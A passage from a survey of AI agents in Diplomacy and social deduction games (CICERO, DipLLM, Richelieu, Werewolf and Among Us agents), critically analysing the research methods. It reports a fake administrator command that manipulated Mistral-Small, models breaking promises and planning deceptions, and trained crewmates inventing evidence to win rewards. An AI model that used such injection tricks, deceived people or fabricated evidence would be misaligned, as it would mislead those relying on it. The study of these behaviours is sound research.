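The researchers told Turkey to use one of six methods and ran 20 trials of each. The methods were reasoning, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey and reply "Yes, my liege." An attempt succeeded if the other power changed its label for Turkey from "enemy" to anything better.

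The fake command succeeded 31% of the time, and lies succeeded 11% of the time. Reasoning and appeals to empathy or fairness hardly worked. The best of the five ordinary methods succeeded about as often as the fake command, which suggests apologies worked much better than lies. But the fake command shifted the labels more than twice as far. GPT-4.1 mini had little success with anything else.

These results cover only the labels that powers gave each other. The trials ended before anyone had to act, so they don't show whether a power that started calling Turkey "unfriendly" would have attacked it. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a stricter measure for CICERO, which required the recipient to change an order. The results also depend heavily on Mistral-Small, since a person would probably dismiss the fake command and a model better trained against such tricks might ignore it.

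### Aggression and broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also used a program that classifies emotions in text to measure how aggressive four models' messages were, over 20 games per model. Messages from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small stayed calm, Qwen3's became more aggressive during the game, and Kimi-K2's started out aggressive and then levelled off. For every model except Mistral-Small, more aggressive messages were correlated with worse relationships. The aggression could be a cause or an effect of those relationships, since a growing power has more wars to fight and more neighbours who fear it.

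Two examples show how differently Kimi-K2 could behave. As France, it threatened Devstral-Small's Italy with a full attack unless Italy pulled its armies back. Italy complied fully, but Kimi-K2 later invaded. As Turkey, it could have defended itself but gave up Constantinople to o3's Russia in return for a ceasefire. Russia kept attacking, and when Kimi-K2 was about to be eliminated, it accepted defeat politely and offered Russia information about Italy.

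The paper takes this to mean that the model bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. However, the two games also differed in country and position. France was winning and Turkey was in trouble, and many people would also change their tone between those situations.

To count broken promises, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out promises in France's messages and then judge whether France's next orders kept them. They analysed eight games for each of the four models:

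| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| To defend or not to attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| To support another player | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini broke the fewest promises (35.2%) and Kimi-K2 the most (51.2%). Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but to give support it must write an exact order, and the harness doesn't list the possible orders for supporting other players. Only about half of the models' orders to support moves succeeded.

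GPT-4o counted a failure to give promised support as a broken promise, so some of these "betrayals" may be mistakes. The study measures promise-keeping but not whether messages matched the model's plan when it sent them.

The judge, GPT-4o, may also be unreliable. When the researchers ran it at three settings on 50 messages, its verdicts agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. This test measures GPT-4o's consistency, not its accuracy.

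### The public games of June 2025

Duffy also organised a series of games that viewers could watch online. Every, the technology publication that hosted the project, lists 18 participating models in *AI Diplomacy*, with seven playing at a time. Each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase.

Only o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reportedly won any of the roughly 15 games. Duffy wrote that o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Claude often chose peace over victory. DeepSeek-R1 role-played heavily and threatened one opponent with "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight."

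These results are anecdotal. Fifteen games have 105 seats, or about six per model if all the models played equally often. If each player had a one-in-seven chance of winning, a model would have about a 40% chance of winning none of its six games. Every also says that the most successful models learned to lie, but the models weren't trained between games, and their wins don't show that lying helped.

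### Why rankings can disagree

Posts from September 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, leads a Diplomacy ranking while lying little, and that Claude models lie the most. These claims are unverified. Checking them would require seeing the ranking and knowing who made it, how it defines a lie and how many games it covers.

Another ranking, CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, is an undated table of 15 models that puts Gemini 3 Pro first with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 57%. It doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, the number of games played, or an explanation of the percentages. The percentages average almost exactly 50%, which would make sense if each were the share of one-on-one comparisons a model won. In that case, each model would need about 400 independent comparisons before the seven-point gap between first and ninth place was clearly more than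 luck.

Even with enough games, a ranking depends on how the organisers set up the test, including the instructions they give the models. In Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, Claude Sonnet 4 was strong without special instructions, while GPT-5 responded more to careful prompting. A ranking might therefore favour Claude if the instructions are basic and GPT-5 if they are tuned. Instructions can also affect honesty. The standard ones in Duffy's harness tell models to expand aggressively and accept nothing short of 18 centres, which makes betrayal more tempting than a goal of surviving or sharing a draw would.

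Message limits also affect the results. A player with five messages can't write privately to all six opponents, so it has to leave somebody out or write to everyone at once. This could favour models that choose their allies well over those that are good at managing many conversations. Limits also change the measured share of messages that are lies, because a model that sends many harmless messages will have a lower share than one that sends only a few important ones.

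Changing the opponents can reverse a ranking of models. *SLS-Bench v1* reports results for So Long Sucker, a four-player game in which players need alliances but must eventually break them. Gemini 3 won 70% of its games against other models but 3.7% against people, while Qwen3 won 50% against models and 9.4% against people. The project describes itself as exploratory, and the two settings may have differed in more than the opponents. Still, tricks that work on language models, such as the fake command in Diplomacy, may do little against people.

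The method of counting lies may matter most for claims about honesty. Suppose that two models play the same number of games with these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 200 |
| Promises | 200 | 50 |
| Broken promises | 80 | 15 |
| Promises it already planned to break when it made them | 20 | 12 |
| Broken promises, as a share of promises | 40% | 30% |
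| Planned breaches, as a share of promises | 10% | 24% |
| Planned breaches, as a share of messages | 2% | 6% |

Model A breaks more of its promises, but model B lies more, judging by the models' plans. Counting every broken promise as a lie would make A appear less honest than B.

A model's overall rate of broken promises also depends on which kinds of promises it makes. Kimi-K2 made many more promises to join attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and all four models often broke these. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 and broken each type as often as before, its overall rate would have risen from about 34% to 40%, closing about a third of the gap between the two models.

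In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models in six simple games in which players announce an action, then privately choose one. The models broke their promises in about 56.6% of the scenarios. Some of these changes could help everybody, or help others at the model's own expense. Most of the models usually didn't mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. This doesn't prove that they were unaware of it, but researchers would have to decide whether to call such cases lies.

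### Tests against people

CICERO played against people in a league, but neither the experiments by Duffy and colleagues nor Every's public games tested a general model against people. Their results can't show whether o3 or any newer model would place higher or lower than CICERO in such a league.

Such a test would be fairly easy to set up. A general model could take one seat against six people, with the same five-minute turns and scoring as CICERO's league. The harness would need some changes, since people write messages whenever they like rather than in three rounds. As with CICERO, 40 games could show whether the model was much better than an average player. But comparing two agents over 40 games each would reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more.

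## Choosing between a separate planner and a language model alone

CICERO is a modular agent, in which one component chooses moves and another writes about them. In an end-to-end agent, such as o3 playing through the harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a single language model does both. Researchers have also built several designs in between:

| Design | Data and computation | Where errors enter | Can words and moves drift apart? |
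|---|---|---|---|
| A planner sets the orders and a language model writes about them (CICERO) | Human games with messages, large-scale self-play, and a search on every turn | Wrong predictions or values, and messages that don't follow the plan | Yes, if the plan changes or the filters miss a contradiction |
| A solver chooses among options that a language model proposes or carries out | Little or no training, but many simulated conversations | Good options missing from the list, and poor estimates of payoffs | Yes, if the message doesn't follow the solver's choice |
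| A language model fine-tuned on game values | Positions labelled by another program's search, then little computation per turn | Mistakes in the labels, and unfamiliar positions | Untested in Diplomacy, because the existing agent sends no messages |
| A prompted language model with memory and reflection | No game records, but several model calls per turn and a store of past games | Misleading memories, misjudged intentions and weak orders | Yes, because nothing makes the orders follow the messages |
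| A prompted language model alone | No training, only the cost of running the model | Misread maps, illegal orders and forgotten agreements | Yes, for the same reason |

A separate planner guarantees legal orders and leaves a record of the plan, but every connection between components can fail. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran a price-negotiation tournament in which one trained program earned less than each of its eight rivals on the shippers' side in two of three market conditions. They traced this to a mismatch between the program's inputs in training and in the tournament.

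### Steering a conversation with a solver

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) treats a conversation as a game in which each move is an instruction to a language model, such as "write assertively". The model writes a message that follows the instruction, the other side replies in the same way, and at the end another language model estimates what each side gained. A solver then works out how often to give each instruction, using counterfactual regret minimisation, a method related to the regret matching that SearchBot used.

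One test of a separate solver used Google's PaLM 2 models to arrange meetings, trade fruit and debate. The solver chose the day to propose, the tone of the message or the style of argument. When both sides began without guidance, a player who switched to the solver's advice gained an average of 0.106 in debates, where a win scores 1 and a loss 0. The average gains were 0.037 for meetings and 0.038 for fruit. Once both sides followed the solver, a player who switched to another available strategy gained at most 0.024 on average. A language model assigned these payoffs, so the debate result in particular depends on which arguments that model scores highly.

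The model also didn't always write in the style the solver chose. When a separate model tried to identify the requested style of 100 debate messages, it was right 75 times. Some of the 25 wrong answers may be the second model's mistakes, but an agent that relies on a solver needs its messages to follow the solver's choices.

The method takes a lot of computation because the number of possible conversations grows quickly with each message. If, for illustration, a player could choose among four tones with three sampled messages for each, every message would multiply the possibilities by 12, and an exchange of four messages would have 20,736 versions. A Diplomacy player has six private conversations at once. To avoid solving every new game, Gemp and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the solver. In equilibrium, players choosing between this network and the unguided model picked the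 network about 76% of the time for fruit trading, but only 44% for meetings.

### DipLLM: choosing orders one unit at a time

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate the results of a search instead of running a solver during play. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on examples from the game. DipLLM plays only no-press Diplomacy, so it never negotiates.

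DipLLM avoids the huge number of possible order combinations by choosing one unit's order at a time. Its prompt describes the board, lists the orders DipLLM has already chosen and offers a few candidates for the next unit. In one example, Turkey has ordered two units to support an attack from the Ionian Sea on Greece. The prompt then offers six possible orders for the fleet in the Ionian Sea, including that attack.

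For a player with $D$ units, the probability of a complete set of orders is therefore a product:

$$\pi(a^1, \dots, a^D \mid s) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi^d(a^d \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^{d-1}).$$

Here $s$ is the board and $a^d$ is the order for unit $d$. The training target for the complete set, $a$, is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a) + \beta \log \tau(a \mid s)\big).$$

As in piKL, $Q$ is the expected score and $\tau$ is the anchor policy. A larger $\beta$ gives the anchor more weight. A small $\beta$ in this formula only reduces the anchor's influence, while a very small $\lambda$ in piKL makes the agent almost always choose the highest-scoring option.

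To turn this target into choices for single units, Xu and colleagues give each order the combined weight of all the complete sets that are still possible after it:

$$Q^d(s, a^1, \dots, a^d) = \log \sum_{a^{d+1}, \dots, a^D} \exp\big(Q(s,a) + \beta \log \tau(a \mid s)\big).$$

The probability of each order is then proportional to $\exp(Q^d)$. Suppose that France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, and that the target gives their four possible combinations these weights (again, the numbers are invented):

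| | Marseilles supports Paris to Burgundy | Marseilles moves to Spain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris moves to Burgundy | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Paris holds | 1 | 2 | 3 |

DipLLM should first order Paris to move with probability 7/10 and then, if Paris moves, order Marseilles to support it with probability 6/7. The combined probability is 6/10, the same as if it chose both orders at once. Xu and colleagues prove that this works for any number of units. If the program chose the two orders independently, Marseilles would support a move that Paris wasn't making 21% of the time, instead of 10%.

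Adding up the weights of every possible set would take too long during training, so Xu and colleagues use only the weight of the complete set that the search selected. In the example, this means using 6 instead of 7 for the move from Paris. The approximation is good if one set is much better than the others. The model then learns to predict each order in the selected sets, with more emphasis on high-weight sets.

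### What DipLLM's results show

DipLLM's training positions came from games played by DipNet, the earlier imitation program. A 256-round piKL search, anchored to DipNet, then evaluated the orders. Xu and colleagues say DipLLM needed only 1.5% of CICERO's training data. They estimated how much data CICERO used from its processor use, up to 448 processors for self-play, because its developers hadn't published an exact figure.

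The 1.5% figure leaves out much of what DipLLM built on. DipNet had learned from human games, the search used an existing value function, and Llama had already been trained on a huge amount of text. The result shows that fine-tuning can take little effort once these exist, not that someone could build such an agent from scratch with 1.5% of the effort.

In the main test, one agent faced six copies of another agent from the same pool, and none of them used search during play:

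| Agent | Average score | Outright wins |
|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| CICERO, without search | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The standard errors of the scores are 0.3 points or less, so DipLLM's lead over CICERO is unlikely to be chance. But in this comparison CICERO had neither its planner nor its messages during play, only the policy that its training produced. Xu and colleagues also report that DipLLM won more than a seventh of its games against six copies of CICERO with search, while taking 10 to 20% as long per turn.

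The language model played much better against six copies of DipNet when it chose orders one unit at a time. When it chose all its orders at once, it scored 0.2% without fine-tuning and 0.8% with it. Choosing unit by unit raised these scores to 9.9% and 29.4%.

DipLLM also benefited from a planner. In a small additional experiment, its score rose from 16.7% without search to 18.1% with five rounds of search and 20.2% with ten. The opponent was DipNet according to the paper's text but CICERO according to the table's caption. CICERO is more plausible, since DipLLM scored 29.4% against DipNet without search.

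In a separate pool of language models, DipLLM scored 60.7%, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini (16.3%), DeepSeek-R1 (14.6%) and GPT-4o (3.7%). So a small model with the right training could easily beat much larger ones at choosing moves. But the larger models were early by 2026 standards, and the test involved no negotiation.

### Richelieu: planning from memory

Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) took nearly the opposite approach in *Richelieu*. Their agent, also called Richelieu, uses a general language model such as GPT-4 without changing its weights. Each turn, the model judges who its allies and enemies are and sets a goal for the next few turns, such as stopping Russia from growing. It then looks up similar situations in its memory and revises the goal based on how well similar goals worked out. Finally, it negotiates and chooses its orders.

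Richelieu builds up this memory through self-play, with copies of the agent playing all seven countries against each other. The agent improves by having more examples to look up. Guan and colleagues used no records of human games, but they did give the model general advice from human writing about Diplomacy, such as allying with distant countries against neighbours. The model's original training text also came from people.

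In one example, Richelieu played France and was winning a war against Austria while Russia grew in the east. Before self-play, Richelieu rejected Austria's request for peace, and Russia won the game. In a similar position after self-play, it offered Austria a truce so that both could oppose Russia, and it finished with the most centres. A single pair of games can't show that memory from self-play caused the better result.

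Guan and colleagues compared Richelieu with CICERO in games with negotiation, giving three countries to one agent and four to the other. The percentages are for each country an agent played:

| Agent | Outright wins | Most centres in a draw | All first places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richelieu, four countries | 6.8% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| CICERO, three countries | 6.0% | 6.9% | 12.9% |
| Richelieu, three countries | 6.7% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
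| CICERO, four countries | 6.1% | 7.0% | 13.1% |

These tables have no error bars. Guan and colleagues describe 1,000 games with each arrangement as typical. If they played that many here, the difference in outright wins could be due to chance, but the difference in all first places probably isn't. This is some evidence that Richelieu did slightly better in this setting.

Unlike CICERO's league, this setting had no human players, and CICERO's models of other players come from human play. Each game also had several copies of each agent, so an agent could do well because its copies cooperated easily with one another. Richelieu and CICERO also differ in their language models, memory and planning, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a separate planner helped or hurt.

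Tests of Richelieu's parts are more informative. In games of three Richelieus against four CICEROs, GPT-4 without any of Richelieu's extra steps won only 0.4% of the time:

| Version | Outright wins |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.4% |
| With judgements about other players | 0.7% |
| With goals for the next few turns | 3.3% |
| With steps for negotiating | 3.8% |
| With reflection on past experience | 5.2% |
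| With memories from self-play | 6.7% |

Setting goals brought the largest improvement, so the language model seems to have needed some planning even without a separate planner. But the researchers added the parts in a fixed order, and each might have contributed a different amount in another order.

Guan and colleagues report that Richelieu also beat CICERO and several earlier programs in no-press games, which have no negotiation. But when Xu and colleagues built a prompted agent using Richelieu's techniques, it did so badly in no-press games that they left it out of their main comparison. A weaker language model or a less careful version of the method could explain this.

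Richelieu can also deliberately make moves that contradict its messages. When negotiating, it considers whether it needs to deceive the other player. In one game, playing Germany, it pretended to accept an alliance with England while offering France a truce. England then attacked Belgium, but the army Richelieu had kept there stopped the attack.

### What a fair comparison would need

To find out what a planner adds, researchers should remove it and change as little else as possible. The same language model could play once with the planner's orders and once with its own. A second test could keep the planner and replace the language model to show how much message quality matters.

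A fair comparison would give the agent with a separate planner and the language model alone the same opponents and the same information. Preferably, each game would include only one test agent, so that copies couldn't help each other. If the planner considers only legal orders, the language model should get a complete list of them, including orders to support other players' units. Otherwise, the test would partly measure how well the model knows the rules.

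Time limits can also decide the result. In the tournament by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 completed and kept a deal in only 2.5% of negotiations because, on the researchers' computer, its replies took longer than the 90 seconds allowed. This is weak evidence about its bargaining skill, though slow replies would be a problem in a five-minute Diplomacy turn. Testing with several time limits would separate the effect of speed from that of bargaining skill.

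Even with equal time limits, one agent can use far more computers than the other. A fair test should give the language model the computation the planner would have used, for instance to write and compare several plans. Training costs should be reported separately, because an agent that is cheap to train can be expensive to run. A set of 20 games in *Democratizing Diplomacy* cost about $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for o3, with no additional training.

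*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports better outcomes from structured negotiation than from free chat. Such results can depend on the model and the software around it, so the paper tests the comparison on two underlying models.

### Whether newer models still need a planner

No published study appears to have added a planner like CICERO's to a current reasoning model in Diplomacy. The closest experiments come from simpler negotiations.

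In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that repeatedly bargain over a price or trade resources. Their agent proposes several strategies and writes a possible next move for each. A second language model reads the earlier negotiations and plays the opponent in simulated continuations, and the agent picks the move that leads to the best results. The researchers report significant improvements across repeated games. By contrast, when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash only read the record of their previous negotiations, their results mostly stayed the same over 20 rounds.

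This planner needs no human game data or trained value function, but it depends on a language model's prediction of how the opponent will respond. When the prediction is uncertain, the simulation favours responses that benefit the agent. This encourages the agent to try new approaches, but it could be risky in Diplomacy, where one wrong prediction about an ally can lose the agent several centres.

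*ASTRA* (2025) relies more on conventional mathematics. Its agent chooses offers using linear programming, a method for finding the best outcome under a set of constraints. It did better than the alternatives against a variety of partners. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests why this may help. It found that a language model's ability to understand its partner is separate from its ability to carry out a strategy over several turns.

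De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also compared nine language models with specialised negotiating programs in simulated negotiations over freight prices. The models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, so the test didn't include the leading models of 2026. The test also used structured price offers, which suit specialised programs better than open conversation does. Several of the researchers work for a freight technology company.

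None of this shows whether a planner's advantage shrinks as language models improve. Guan and colleagues provide limited evidence from Richelieu, whose self-play memory they tested with four language models. With the memory, GPT-4 went from 1.5 points below CICERO's win rate to 0.7 above it, and the weakest model, ERNIE Bot, went from 4 points below to 1.6 below. All four gained a little over two points, so the stronger models benefited about as much as the weaker ones. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test measured the benefit of a memory rather than a planner.

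A direct test would compare an older and a newer model, each with and without a planner. If single-game scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a ten-point change in the planner's advantage between the two models would take about 200 games for each of the four combinations, or 800 in total. Playing that many games is feasible against programs but very hard against people.

A separate planner's advantage will probably shrink somewhat as language models make fewer mistakes in writing orders. It is less clear whether they will learn to weigh thousands of combinations of simultaneous moves as reliably as a search does, but they might learn to write and run such a search themselves. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite work by Lehrach and colleagues in which agents that searched a model of the game written by a language model usually beat a language model that chose moves directly.

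## Playing and testing Werewolf, Avalon and Mafia

In Diplomacy, a planner can find good moves on the board while a language model handles the conversation about them. Social deduction games give a planner much less to analyze, because most of the play is talk. In these games, a small team whose members know who their teammates are hides among a larger team, which tries to identify them by talking and voting.

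Werewolf and Mafia are two names for much the same game. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a seven-player version with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and three ordinary villagers. Each night, the werewolves choose a victim, the seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and the doctor protects one player. Each day, the survivors speak in turn and vote to remove somebody. The villagers' side, which includes the seer and the doctor, wins by removing both werewolves. The werewolves win once they equal the other players in number.

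In Avalon, players vote on who goes on each quest, and evil players can secretly make a quest fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to hide this knowledge, because the evil side can still win at the end by identifying Merlin.

Diplomacy players can hide their plans only until everybody reveals their orders, but a werewolf may hide its role for the whole game, so other players can rarely check a statement against later events. Votes and deaths provide a few clues, and Avalon adds quest results, but most of the evidence is what players say. The teams also never change, unlike alliances in Diplomacy. A Diplomacy player can often do well by being honest, while a werewolf who admits its role will soon lose.

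### How much one accusation should count

Suppose that you are an ordinary villager in the seven-player game, and everybody survived the first night. Two of the other six players are werewolves, so each has a one-in-three chance of being one. Anna speaks first and accuses Ben. (The players and numbers are invented.)

How much this should change your mind depends on how likely Anna was to say it in each possible case. Bayes' rule combines that likelihood with what you believed before:

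$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(E \mid H')\,P(H')}.$$

Here $H$ is one possible set of roles and $E$ is the accusation. There are 15 possible pairs of werewolves among the six players. Suppose each villager accuses one of the other six players at random, and each werewolf accuses one of the five players on the villagers' side at random.

| Who is a werewolf? | Chance before | Chance that Anna accuses Ben | Chance after |
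|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 1/15 | 0 | 0% |
| Anna but not Ben | 4/15 | 1/5 | 32% |
| Ben but not Anna | 4/15 | 1/6 | 27% |
| Neither | 6/15 | 1/6 | 41% |

Anna's accusation has lowered the chance that Ben is a werewolf from 33% to 27%. If she is a villager, she chose him at random and her accusation is no evidence about him, but if she is a werewolf, it means that he isn't her partner.

Real accusations usually have some basis, and a player may also claim to be the seer:

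| What Anna says, and how people play | Chance that Ben is a werewolf | Chance that Anna is |
|---|---|---|
| Accuses Ben, when villagers are twice as likely to name any given werewolf as any given villager | 39% | 31% |
| Claims to be the seer and to have found that Ben is a werewolf, when each werewolf would invent such a claim 10% of the time | 68% | 32% |
| Makes the same claim, when each werewolf would invent one 50% of the time | 29% | 71% |

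The last two rows assume that a real seer always announces a werewolf at once and that no other villager pretends to be the seer. A real seer finds a werewolf on the first night only a third of the time, but a werewolf can invent a discovery whenever it likes. If werewolves often do this, Anna's claim makes her more likely than Ben to be a werewolf. An agent therefore needs a good idea of how its opponents behave, as well as what they have said.

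*The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026), an analysis of the television game *The Traitors*, notes that random voting is optimal for players who have no real information, but that it lets the traitors coordinate their votes unnoticed. It proposes that everyone instead vote in a fixed pattern, such as for the person on their left, so that a traitor who votes differently stands out.

### Learning from past games without training

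Early Werewolf programs mostly used fixed message formats or templates. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-3.5 act as all seven players in ordinary language, without changing the model.

Because GPT-3.5 could read only a limited amount of text at once, each agent received the 15 latest messages, some earlier messages that simple rules had marked as informative, and a summary it had written after answering questions about the game. After each game, the software stored the summaries and what the agents had said next. It gave winners a higher score the sooner the game ended, and did the reverse for losers. In later games, agents on the villagers' side looked up similar situations, and the model turned them into advice.

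The villagers' side won more often and games lasted longer with 10 or 20 stored games, but there was no clear trend with 30 or 40. Each test had 50 games, so the standard error of a win rate was up to seven percentage points, and chance could explain some of this instability. The advice could also be too vague to help. For example, one player received advice to vote to kill someone based on its observations and analysis.

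Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues intended the werewolves, which had no stored games, to serve as a constant standard. But the werewolves' behaviour changed too, including how often they hid their role or misled others. The same model can evidently play differently when the other players say different things, so its opponents' results reflect more than their own improvement.

Language models were generally weak at these games in 2023. *AvalonBench* (2023) reports that they could lose to even the simplest rule-based players.

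### Learning which statement to make

Zelai Xu and colleagues thought part of the problem was that language models favour some actions for no good reason. In 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 always worked out that it should choose at random, but then chose rock too often. In Werewolf, a language-model agent tended to kill player 0 on the first night, which a doctor could exploit.

Their agent avoids this by separating the suggestion of actions from the choice between them:

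1. A language model sorts what it has heard into facts, probable truths and probable lies, and rates each player's reliability from 1 to 10.
2. It suggests several different actions. Before a discussion, these are alternative statements.
3. A smaller network, trained by reinforcement learning, compares numerical summaries of the situation and the suggestions, then picks one.

This network chooses the message, whereas CICERO's planner chooses orders and a language model writes the messages. The network trained against its own earlier versions and against language models with fixed styles of play.

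The training corrected some clear mistakes. On the first night, a doctor has no reason to trust anyone else, so its best choice is to protect itself. The trained agent did this 94% of the time, while the language model protected somebody else 38% of the time.

In games against the full agent, removing the trained network cut the win rate from 30% to 23% for villagers and from 70% to 61% for werewolves. Then limiting the agent to a single suggestion made almost no further difference, so giving the language model more options helped little without the trained network to choose between them.

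The researchers also recruited 160 people. In one set of games, six people played with a seventh player who was either a person or an agent, and everybody knew which players were programs:

| Seventh player | Win rate as a villager | Win rate as a werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing its own actions | 29% ± 6 | 54% ± 8 |
| Agent with the trained network | 36% ± 5 | 67% ± 6 |
| Person | 38% ± 7 | 66% ± 8 |

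The trained agent did about as well as a person, but if the margins are standard errors, the true difference could be more than ten points in either direction. The comparison is with average players, not experts.

Two later agents were built by training the language model as well. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) describes a method that sorts statements from 1,000 games into a few groups for each role. It uses counterfactual regret minimisation, which Gemp and colleagues used to steer conversations, to work out how often to use each group, and then fine-tunes the language model. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) describes an agent trained on examples of good and bad play from games with several models. In nine-player Werewolf, it won 61% of games on average against other programs and 60% against expert human players. When judges were tested on whether they could tell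 its conversation from a human's, they were right 48.9% of the time, about what guessing would give if they had two options.

### Searching for good moves in Avalon

Avalon has enough moves besides talking to make search useful. In *Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes a short program that estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position. The agent then chooses its votes and quest actions using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones.

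The language model improves its program by studying games between copies of the agent. It looks for positions where the estimate was far from the search result or the final result, proposes a change and tests the new version against other strong ones. The software keeps a list of ideas and their results so that an idea that helped one version can be tried on another.

Searching through possible sentences would take far too long, so the agent uses a worksheet to prepare its statements. In one example, it writes down which players it suspects and why, then drafts a remark that casts doubt on them without accusing them directly. Light and colleagues improved the worksheet and the move program separately before combining them.

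Ten people played 30 six-player games, each time with five copies of the agent, and the agent's win rate was comparable to theirs. With 30 games, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine points, so this is only weak evidence that the agent and the people were equally good. The agent varied its actions more than people did, which made its role harder to guess.

### Training a model to speak and listen

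*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of the video game *Among Us*. Crewmates do tasks in a small grid of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. Players see what happens in their own room, so they can have direct evidence, unlike Werewolf players. When somebody reports a body, the players talk and vote.

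Rewarding crewmates only for winning teaches them little about conversation, because they may send a useful message and still lose. Sarkar and colleagues therefore asked every living crewmate, before the discussion and after each message, whom it would vote out, and used the answers in two ways.

To train listening, they penalised a crewmate for giving the true impostor, $q$, a low probability:

$$L = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau).$$

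Here $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard, and $\pi(q \mid \tau)$ is its probability of voting for the impostor. To train speaking, they rewarded a message by how much it changed the crewmates' total belief in the right answer:

$$r = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}.$$

In an invented example, three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the impostor. If a message changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.3, and the speaker earns 0.4.

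The original language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, won less than 20% of its games. The full method won about twice as often as reinforcement learning alone. Most of the extra benefit came from training the model to listen, and the speaking reward added relatively little. After several rounds of training against impostors that had learned to mislead them, the crewmates still won 51 to 56% of games.

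Crewmates learned to accuse suspects and describe what they had seen, but they also invented evidence. This makes sense because the reward depends on whether a message moves others towards the right answer, not on whether it is true. A crewmate who saw nothing gets no reward for saying so, but can get a large one for inventing a sighting of the real impostor.

When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes adopted the convention of saying nothing, so only the impostor spoke and everybody voted it out. The crewmates won nearly every game this way at first, but an impostor that knew the convention could stay quiet too. As in Diplomacy, self-play had produced a convention that works only with partners who share it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate unchanged during training. They also penalised messages for departing too far from the original language model,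 much as piKL penalises moves that people rarely make. If the penalty was too weak, the agents began to send random text.

### Joining a conversation with people

Most of these agents speak in a fixed order, while people in a group chat decide for themselves when to write. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, built a Mafia agent that also chooses when to write. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, first decides whether to speak and then writes the message. The agent is prompted to talk more if it has sent less than its share of messages and to hold back if it has sent more. It also waits one second per word to imitate typing.

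The researchers ran 21 games with 64 people, who knew that each game included one agent but not which player it was. The agent sent about as many messages per day phase as a person and won about as often, although 21 games are too few to detect a small difference. Its messages averaged 11 words, compared with four for people's, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

After the games, players correctly identified the agent in 59.6% of their answers. This is far better than chance, since guessing among about seven other players would be right only about 15% of the time. Eckhaus and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people struggled to detect the agent, and many did answer incorrectly.

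The players who talked most were especially likely to be voted out. CICERO wrote more than the average person and benefited from it, but the same habit might be dangerous in Mafia. Suspicion may also have made players talk more, since a player whom everybody accuses has more reason to reply.

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) tested GRAIL, an Avalon agent that combines a language model with a separate probability model. In games with three people, GRAIL won 67% of 15 games, while an agent that relied on a reasoning model won 27% of another 15. The paper reports a 96.7% probability that GRAIL is the better agent. This fits the earlier worked example, in which it was easy to misjudge by intuition how much to suspect a player.

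Early in these games, GRAIL rated good and evil players about equally likely to be evil. The paper takes this as a sign that people deceive better than language-model agents do. *Hidden in Plain Text* concluded the opposite about Mafia, so who deceives better may depend on the game, the models and who is trying to detect the lies.

### Separating deceiving from detecting

Suppose werewolves win 80% of games in which copies of model X play every role. X may be very good at lying or very bad at noticing lies. We can't tell which from its overall win rate, because X plays both sides and so wins and loses every game.

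Swapping the roles between two models can separate these abilities. The table shows how often the villagers win (the numbers are invented):

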